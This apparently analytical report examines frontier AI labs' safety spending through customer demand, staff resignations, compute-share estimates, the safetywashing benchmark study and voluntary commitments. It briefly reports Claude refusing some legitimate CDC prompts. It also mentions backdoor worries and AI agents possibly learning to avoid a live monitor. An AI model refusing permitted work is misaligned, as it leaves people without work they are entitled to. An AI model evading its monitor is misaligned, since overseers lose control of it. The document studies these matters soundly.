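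Claude's weekly US downloads were about 20 times higher than in January, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports Similarweb's caution that politics might not be the only cause. Some people probably downloaded Claude because it was suddenly in the news. Others may have been angry with the Trump administration and had no view on autonomous weapons. Many would have used the free version and paid nothing.

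Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion by its confidential stock market filing in June, and to about $68 billion by the third quarter. Anthropic was already growing fast and released more capable models during the same months, so the increase may not mean that customers rewarded the refusal. The growth could also hide a serious loss. If the dispute had cost the company $3 billion a year in sales, that would be less than 5% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter.

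The refusal is a poor test of demand for safety research. Keeping two prohibitions in a contract takes almost no computing power. A customer who chose Claude because of them was supporting a limit on how governments use AI, and may have had no opinion on how much Anthropic should spend studying its models.

### What buyers ask for

There is little direct evidence on whether customers pay for safety. A good experiment would offer purchasing managers two equally capable models, one with much better protection against severe risks, and raise the safer model's price until they chose the other. No such result seems to be public for frontier models. A survey asking whether "safety" matters would be much less informative, because nearly everyone would say yes and the word can mean anything from preventing data leaks to preventing human extinction.

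Procurement rules are more informative, since a supplier that fails them loses the sale. Before the dispute, the US government put Anthropic through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest level of federal cloud security authorisation for unclassified information. Private buyers seem to have similar concerns. *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, a commentary from the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists reliability and security among the qualities under intense scrutiny in the market.

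The department, by contrast, made a supplier's own ethical limits grounds for turning it down. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". At the February meeting he told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

The department did raise one worry that research on severe risks also addresses. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that the military would be relying on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Interpretability research aims to reduce this uncertainty. But the department later signed agreements with other suppliers whose models are also black boxes, so it seems unlikely that it would have paid much for the research.

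Businesses also care whether a supplier will still be able to serve them next year. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. A lab that takes a costly stand on safety may therefore worry even customers who agree with it. The military drew a similar lesson and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider".

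### When a precaution gets in the way

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which had more restrictions than Claude Gov. The order doesn't say what the prompts were, but a question about a dangerous virus can look the same whether it comes from a disease expert or a terrorist, so precautions against biological weapons are likely to annoy some of the most legitimate customers.

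Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Government lawyers later cited the episode against the company, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the fix or thought the restrictions were malicious. A lab can apparently keep a strict filter for the public and loosen it for customers whose work it can verify. Loosening the filter takes staff time for each customer, and small companies with equally good reasons for asking may not get the same attention.

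Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of the risk that attackers would use it. At first only about 40 organisations had access, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple, and by June there were about 150. Many others would presumably have bought it. The amount of lost sales is unknown but may have been modest, because Anthropic was already short of chips to serve its existing customers. Fudan University sees the restriction as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's position in the market. The restriction could be both a precaution and a way to attract customers, since saying that a model is too dangerous to sell also tells buyers that it is very capable.

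## What do labs tell their own staff, and how have staff responded?

Labs tell their staff that AI could be catastrophic, and that people who take the danger seriously should therefore be the ones to build it. Many employees accept this argument. Others have resigned publicly since 2024, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. Very few people in either group have said how much money or compute their employer puts into safety.

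### Why a lab needs its staff to believe it

Few people can do research on controlling advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that in early 2024 the company had only about 30 people working on the safety of AI at or above human level. At that size, each resignation removed about 3% of the group. Someone who resigns can also tell the public why, and people will listen because outsiders have little other information.

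Anthropic depends on its employees' trust more than most labs do. Nolan reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Five people familiar with the company, three of them former employees, told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

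Anthropic's early staff did not all join for the same reason. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a lunch in the months after October 2022, when the company had about forty people. Someone said they had all joined because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

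### Memos, interviews and pledges

Dario Amodei presents his views to Anthropic's staff in essays, long Slack memos, and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces much of a Washington Post report on these talks and the culture around them. Staff got a much clearer warning about AI risk than investors did. In a 2022 memo that later surfaced in court records, Amodei put the chance that human-level AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent. Four years later, investors read in the S-1 only that AI "could pose" such a risk.

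Anthropic also screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager texted one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Such screening may help a company keep its mission when there is a lot of money to be made, but it also fills the company with people who already trust it and may be slow to notice when it changes. A former employee who left in 2026 described a pervasive belief that because Anthropic was responsible, "it's responsible to acquire more power".

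Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and saying that all the co-founders had done so. He agreed, though he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. When a sushi chef came to the office one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would have been better.

Vendrov had also understood that he could help decide how Anthropic would deploy its models to do good, but he found that people senior to him had already made most of those decisions. The company was pursuing "boring use cases", such as automating customer support, to earn revenue so that it could raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to fit them in.

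Vendrov acknowledges that his account is one junior employee's memory of a few months. He also found the leaders very responsive to criticism, and he was unhappy partly because he didn't see how Anthropic's approach to alignment would work on much more capable models. But his account shows how an employee can be told that safety comes first and still spend most of the week on other work.

### Equity and silence at OpenAI

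For years, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticise it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for some was worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo, who had quit that April, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

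Altman apologised within a day or so. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then reported that company documents containing such terms carried Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from the promises they had made.

That removed the worst of the problem but left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* also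 reports their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety.

Because of confidentiality, even former employees who feel free to criticize a lab may leave out the spending figures that would best support their criticism. They can usually call the lab reckless, because that is an opinion, but the share of chips that went to the safety team is company information, and revealing it could bring a lawsuit.

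### Who left OpenAI, and why

Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of those 30 people were still at OpenAI by August 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten of those who had left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and the co-founder John Schulman. If those ten and Kokotajlo himself all belonged to the original 30, they account for 11 of the roughly 14 departures. This makes the estimate plausible, though it rests on one person's knowledge of former colleagues.

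If a company loses 15% of its staff in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose four or five people. OpenAI lost 14 in eight months, about three times as many.

Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and said they had not coordinated. He suspected others shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and wasn't ready for it, but said he couldn't speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate. In that reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the estimate or offer another figure.

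At least one person on Goldman's list, Schulman, explained his departure very differently. He wrote that August that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, not because he lacked support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment research. Leike, who had also gone to Anthropic, had publicly said the opposite. Schulman's account is also hard to reconcile with the Superalignment team's complaints about chips, unless support varied a lot between teams or he was being polite. As a co-founder, he probably got resources more easily than most researchers did.

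The count also leaves out people OpenAI hired in the meantime and those who continued similar work elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could continue that work. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left that November and later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati.

Several former OpenAI employees complained about limits on what they could publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of human-level AI and a growing role for the communications and lobbying staff. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint when he resigned two months later. The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left in September 2025, told colleagues in an internal message that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. These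 complaints are about publication rather than budgets, but the public gets less safety for the money when a lab funds research and then withholds the awkward results.

### Resignations at Anthropic

Anthropic escaped most of this criticism until 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned that February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril" from several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Sharma also claimed that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and published the full letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*.

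Sharma did not describe those pressures or mention money or chips. In the letter, he thanked Anthropic for its willingness to make difficult decisions and said he had achieved what he wanted to there, including putting defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into use. He wrote in a footnote that two internal documents go into more detail, one of them about strengthening the safety mission through transparency and accountability inside the company. He said he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevent it.

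Jacob Coxon was much blunter when he resigned in early September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

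That is a criticism of the race, not a claim that Anthropic neglects safety research. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but never called it fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future because under pressure to race "you have to cut corners".

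Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to go. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as publicly. These facts make it hard to argue that he was trying to profit, though they don't show that he was right.

A third Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, explained how good intentions might produce the problem that worried Coxon. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team and quit in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) reasons that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety that protect the lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind.

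By this account, the strategy that staff heard changed over time. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. This matters for safety spending because a manager who sincerely thinks that Anthropic's lead protects the world can move chips from a safety experiment to the next model and regard that as the safer choice.

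The Next Web found no corporate response to Coxon in the days after his post. Around that time, however, Anthropic said it had begun to put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflict, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. In November a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. That statement answers the charge of betrayal in general terms but doesn't cover what happens when a safety team and a product team want the same chips.

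### The people who stayed

Some of the replies to Coxon came from colleagues who had no plans to leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

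If Marks is right, the people who set the budgets already believe the danger is real. If a safety team at such a company runs short of chips, it is probably because its leaders consider something else even more urgent, such as keeping up with a rival.

Hubinger's defence is about effort, and it could hold whether safety gets too little money, too much, or faces a problem that money can't yet solve. Other safety-minded people have judged the labs worth joining. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He spoke only for himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), but showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Staff also move between labs in both directions. VKTR reports that the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro left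 Anthropic for OpenAI around the time Sharma resigned. Such a move shows where a researcher would rather work, which may depend on pay, colleagues or seniority as much as on access to chips.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff have also acted together without resigning. In early 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to back Anthropic against the Pentagon and refuse the same two military uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

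A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

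SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total passed 1,300 within days. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn (rounded) |
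|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an unreliable count of staff, but Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, which fits how Anthropic hires. Meta's chief scientist and other Meta staff signed. Mowshowitz thought xAI was conspicuously missing at first, but two days later Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed it among the signatories' employers.

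OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Amodei signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees could therefore sign with little fear of angering management, so the letter is weak evidence of a staff revolt and better evidence that the labs' leaders also worry about the pace of development.

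The letter achieved agreement partly by leaving out points of dispute. The critic Brendan McCord, whose essay MINT Research summarises, complained that it found consensus "at an altitude where the main disagreement disappears". For instance, OpenAI did not want a federal evaluator to be able to block a model's release, while Anthropic had proposed giving government that power.

The letter also contained no demands on the employers. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported it, separately wants labs to move resources into alignment, where he thinks they are "all massively underinvesting". One signatory at OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, wrote that recent events had shown "we need to dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment". A demand for a minimum share of compute would have been much harder for the companies to endorse.

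### What a resignation can show about spending

People who resign in protest may not be representative of a lab's staff, since they are likely to be more worried or disappointed than their colleagues and more willing to give up pay. Those who stay aren't a neutral sample either, because the hiring process, their shares and a belief that they can do more good inside all influence who is there. Asking only one group would give a distorted picture of the lab, and averaging the two groups' answers wouldn't necessarily fix it.

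Counting resignations is even less reliable, because the count depends partly on how many safety researchers a lab employs, and a lab with none has none to lose. Suppose ten of one lab's 200 safety researchers quit in protest, and one of another lab's five does. The first lab has ten times as many resignations and will probably get more bad headlines, though it lost 5% of its safety staff and the second lost 20%.

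What the person could see also matters. Coxon worked on training models and had been at Anthropic for four months, so he could describe the mood there but probably knew little about how the company divided its chips. Leike's complaint about compute is much better evidence, even though he was unhappy, because his team had to ask for chips and OpenAI could have shown that it had granted the requests.

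## How much do labs spend on safety, as far as anyone can tell?

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026. This is the firmest number available, because the company measured how it used its own chips. For other labs, outsiders mostly have to rely on staff counts, publications and rough cost estimates. A lab that spends more on safety doesn't necessarily get safer models, or even know whether its models are safer.

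### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside figures on how much of its research is done by AI itself and how well it oversees its AI agents. Wheatley reported that this came days after Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic wanted the metrics to help the public monitor the pace of AI development, which is a slightly different purpose from accounting for safety spending.

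Anthropic's 6% estimate covers the research with the least commercial incentive behind it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company called the estimate conservative because it left out work that advances both safety and capabilities. It also left out the compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic's total for everything it might call safety must therefore be higher.

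Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, favour a similarly strict rule for monitoring a slowdown. They consider dropping narrow safety work from the exempt categories if it proves too hard to judge. A lab's measured safety share could then fall to almost nothing without any change in its research. Figures produced by such rules are therefore best treated as low estimates of a lab's safety spending.

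Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs much less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't represent the whole effort. This is fair, since a researcher can spend weeks studying a model's answers and cost the company little besides a salary. But a small share can also mean that researchers can't get the chips they want, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. We would need to know how much compute the safety teams asked for to tell whether they needed little or were denied more.

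A single week is also a weak sample, because labs use compute unevenly. Suppose a lab's final training runs take a tenth of its research compute over a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, and all happen within ten weeks. During those weeks, they would use about half of the research compute. If safety researchers always got the same fraction of the rest, a 6% share measured in one of those weeks would mean about 11% over the whole year, while a 6% share measured in any other week would mean about 5.4%.

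Anthropic also chose which week to report. There is no sign that it picked a flattering one, but a lab that published only one week of data a year could easily do so. Regularly published figures would be much better evidence. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes, and labs don't yet share a method for producing them.

Press reports disagree about what another number from the same week means. 凤凰网 writes that safety's share rises to about 12% if only research done by AI is counted. EconoTimes writes that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, which is not a measure of safety work. At least one of them has probably misread the disclosure. Both give 6% for safety, so that figure is more reliable.

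### What is it 6% of?

Research compute is only part of a lab's total. If research takes 60% of all compute, then 6% of research compute is 3.6% of the total. The 60% is illustrative, but it fits Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's spending in 2025. The same calculation gives different results for the two Chinese labs with published accounts:

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share of the two | What 6% of research compute would be |
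|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | 3.6% |
| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 4.7% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 5.7% |

The last column applies Anthropic's share to all three companies to show the effect of the denominator, not to estimate what Minimax or Z.ai spends on safety. A lab with few customers will look more committed than a popular one by this measure, even if both give safety researchers the same fraction of the research chips.

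Anthropic's balance may have shifted since 2025. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a theoretical paper by a Texas A&M University economist, cites Anthropic's accounts as showing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of compute spending. If the rest went to research, safety's 6% share of research compute would be roughly 3.7% to 4.4% of the total. But that remainder may also include free users and the company's internal use of Claude, so the true figure could be lower.

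Gan's model starts with a lab that gives 5% of all its compute to safety. Gan cites Anthropic's 6% alongside that assumption, but Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute only. Research takes 55% of all compute in Gan's hypothetical lab, so safety gets about 9% of research compute, roughly 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure is closer to Anthropic's figure, with about 6% of research compute going to research that barely affects capabilities.

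Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 3.6% of that is roughly $360 million. This estimate assumes that the July week was typical, that research took 60% of the money and that safety researchers used chips of average cost. It excludes salaries, classifiers and security. The company was probably spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on safety in the broad sense, but any more precise figure from outside the company would be a guess.

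### Why 6% is not less than 20%

Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic does less. OpenAI's figure was a pledge that covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, while Anthropic's is a measured share of the research compute it used in one week three years later, when labs had far more chips.

A smaller percentage of a lab's compute can be a larger amount if the total has grown enough. If a lab starts with 100 units of compute and triples it every year, as in the earlier example, it has 2,700 units in the fourth year. A fifth of the original chips provides 20 units a year, but 3.6% of the fourth-year total is about 97, nearly five times as much.

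The two percentages also cover different work. OpenAI's pledge was for aligning superintelligence, which is a narrower subject than safety research. But OpenAI could have met the pledge partly with work that also improved products, and Anthropic's rule excludes such work. So we couldn't convert one percentage into the other even if we knew how much compute each company had.

### What is known about the other labs

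The closest figure for OpenAI comes from the four people who told the *New Yorker* that the Superalignment team had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Anthropic's total share, if it was around 3.6%, was two to four times as large. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because it compares one team in 2023 and 2024 with safety research across a whole company in 2026. OpenAI said more recently that safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute needs, but comparing that with Anthropic's 6% would be unfair to Anthropic, because monitoring is a safeguard and the 6% leaves out Anthropic's classifiers.

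For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, even the total is hard to establish. Epoch AI (2026) estimates how much compute these labs, OpenAI and Anthropic each use, but doesn't separate out safety. It combines company disclosures and press reports with figures such as electricity capacity and spending, because developers rarely say exactly which chips they have. Its estimates for Meta and Google DeepMind are especially uncertain. Google rents many of its chips to other companies or uses them for its other businesses, so dividing Google DeepMind's safety spending by Google's compute would be a mistake.

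Epoch AI compares different kinds of chips by converting them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, based on how many basic operations they can do per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion matters for estimating a safety team's share of computing power because a lab may not distribute its best chips evenly. Suppose a lab has 1,000 of each kind and gives its safety team 200 H100s. The team has 10% of the chips but only about 6% of the computing power. One of the *New Yorker*'s sources complained of a similar problem at OpenAI.

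Researchers who need a figure therefore have few to choose from. Gan assumed a safety share for the model, and the only figure from a real lab listed beside it is Anthropic's 6%.

### Counting people and papers

Headcount is the oldest substitute for spending data, as in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 30 people at OpenAI in early 2024. It is most helpful when someone who knows the researchers counts them by the problem they work on. Companies' own counts are often much vaguer. Anthropic writes that "hundreds of people" there work to safeguard against AI's risks. In a company of about 5,000, that could mean 200 people (4% of staff) or 900 (18%), and it could include people who investigate misuse as well as those who study future models.

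Even an exact count of safety staff would miss people who spend part of their time on safety, which matters more as labs break up dedicated teams. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies track measures such as how researchers divide their time. Tracking time would be fairer to a lab that spreads safety work across its teams, but a manager could make the figures look better by reclassifying tasks, much as they could by reclassifying compute.

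AI is also making headcount less informative. 凤凰网 reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. If this continues, a small safety team with enough chips to run many AI researchers could outdo a large one without them. Anthropic's caveat about compute will probably weaken too, because even if safety research needs few chips when people do it, it will need many more when AI does, as Jan Leike expected at OpenAI in 2023.

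Anyone can count a lab's published papers, and the count roughly shows which subjects its researchers work on and are allowed to discuss. But it is a very poor guide to what the work cost. A paper that tests existing models on a set of questions, which takes little compute compared with training a new model, counts the same as one that took a year on thousands of chips. Labs also publish selectively. A company that becomes more secretive will publish fewer safety papers even if its safety budget grows, and one that wants a reputation for safety can publish work it would once have kept as an internal memo.

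### Cost estimates and percentages without a method

Company accounts ought to be a better source than either, but the available breakdowns have no line for safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses spreads safety spending across research compute, compute for customers, and staff and other costs. If Anthropic had doubled its safety payroll from, say, $100 million to $200 million, the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs would have risen by just over 3%, and nobody outside the company could have told why.

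Epoch AI also inferred some of the figures. It added Anthropic's projected loss to its revenue to get total expenses, and used a reported gross margin of 40% to estimate what the company spent on answering customers' queries. Minimax and Z.ai published detailed accounts, so Epoch AI could separate staff from other costs. Staff made up 15% of expenses at Minimax and 23% at Z.ai, but neither figure separates safety researchers from other staff.

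*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a web page of estimates from when Anthropic had about 2,500 employees, gives more specific percentages. It estimates that safety and alignment make up 5% to 8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, compared with 1% to 3% of costs at competitors. These figures would be important if they were right.

But the page's figures are hard to interpret, because it lists safety as a separate cost from staff and computing, although safety spending consists largely of both. It is unclear whether safety researchers' salaries are counted under safety, staff or both. Its examples of safety spending include Constitutional AI, which Anthropic's own measurement might exclude because the technique also improves products. The page puts training and experiments at 25% to 30% of costs, while Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put research compute at 42% of a similar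 total.

Anthropic's 6% doesn't confirm the 5% to 8% figure, although the numbers are similar, because one is a share of all costs and the other a share of research compute. People are most likely to repeat the comparison with competitors, which needs a consistent definition of safety across several companies that don't publish one. Without knowing how someone arrived at such a figure, we can't correct it when better data appear or say what would prove it wrong. The 5% to 8% figure shouldn't be used to rank the labs.

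### Does more spending make models safer?

Even if every lab published perfect figures, we would know how hard each one was trying, at least in money, but not how much it was achieving. A lab could spend heavily on a method that doesn't work and achieve less than a lab that found a cheap method that works.

Extra safety spending may also buy less and less. In Gan's model, half of what a lab learns about safety comes without any dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by about 36%. Gan assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, and nobody knows the real relationship. But if returns do diminish, a lab with twice another's safety share could be much less than twice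 as safe. Timing also matters in the model, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger.

Measuring safety directly might avoid the need to know how much labs spend on it. Labs often report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model is honest, fair or hard to misuse. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether these tests measure safety or just capability. If more capable models automatically score higher, a lab could present an ordinary product improvement as progress on safety.

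Ren and colleagues first reduced each model's capability to one number. They took its scores on twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly large model for the time, scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among the 26 chat models they studied.

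They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They also compared the safety rankings with the compute used to train each model, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

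Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues examined two common tests of alignment with human preferences. In MT-Bench, an AI judge grades a model's answers in 80 conversations, and its scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with training compute. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the corresponding correlations were 62.1% and 61.5%.

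The general capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench was more closely correlated with general capability than these benchmarks typically were with each other. A lab that trained a larger model and did no new safety work could expect a better MT-Bench score, and could advertise this as better alignment.

These two tests are easy to criticize, however. People prefer answers from a more capable model, and few researchers who worry about losing control of AI would accept those preferences as evidence of safety. The high correlations are a good reason to distrust a lab that offers such scores as proof of safety, but not to think that safety research in general achieves nothing. Ren and colleagues point out that some methods have made models much more robust without making them more capable overall. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't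 make a benchmark good, since a useless test could have one too.

A score that rises with capability can also reflect a real benefit, since users are safer if more capable models make fewer careless mistakes. But the lab would have got that benefit from its ordinary spending on better models, so it can't credit the safety budget. Seeing what the safety budget achieved would require comparing models of similar capability. If a new model scores ten points higher than the last one, and better capability alone would normally add eight, safety work can explain at most about two.

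Ren and colleagues recommended that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, because they found this hard to predict. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may differ for today's much more capable systems. Two years later, Chan and colleagues were still calling for better data, including data on whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety. They note that most existing evidence comes from capability benchmarks.

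Figures from inside a lab can be just as ambiguous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that its live monitoring had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. If the live monitoring blocked half as many actions next year, the agents might have become better behaved or better at avoiding the monitor.

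## Do public safety commitments change what labs do?

Public commitments seem to have led AI labs to publish more about safety and to build some safeguards sooner. There is much less evidence that they lead labs to make large sacrifices. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop development if their models became too dangerous. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic later slowed some of their training.

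A lab can keep a safety promise that has no effect on what it does. Suppose a lab promises to publish the results of its safety tests and then does so for every new model. If it was already publishing them, its conduct hasn't changed. If a new law was about to require publication, the promise may have made no difference. We can tell whether a lab kept a promise by comparing the promise with a record of what the lab did, but we also need a record from before the promise to tell whether its conduct changed. Establishing that the promise caused the change requires knowing what the lab would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

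Most of the evidence is about whether labs kept their promises, and sometimes even that is missing, as with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute. The spread of safety frameworks is a rare case where we can see conduct change. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Companies had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. But California, New York and the European Union were also moving to require such frameworks, so some of the companies might have written one anyway.

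### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and research into risks to society. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they had followed through.

The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched the documents each company had released by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

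The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

These scores measure public disclosure, so a company would get no points for keeping all its promises in secret but could get full marks for describing a small programme convincingly. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it.

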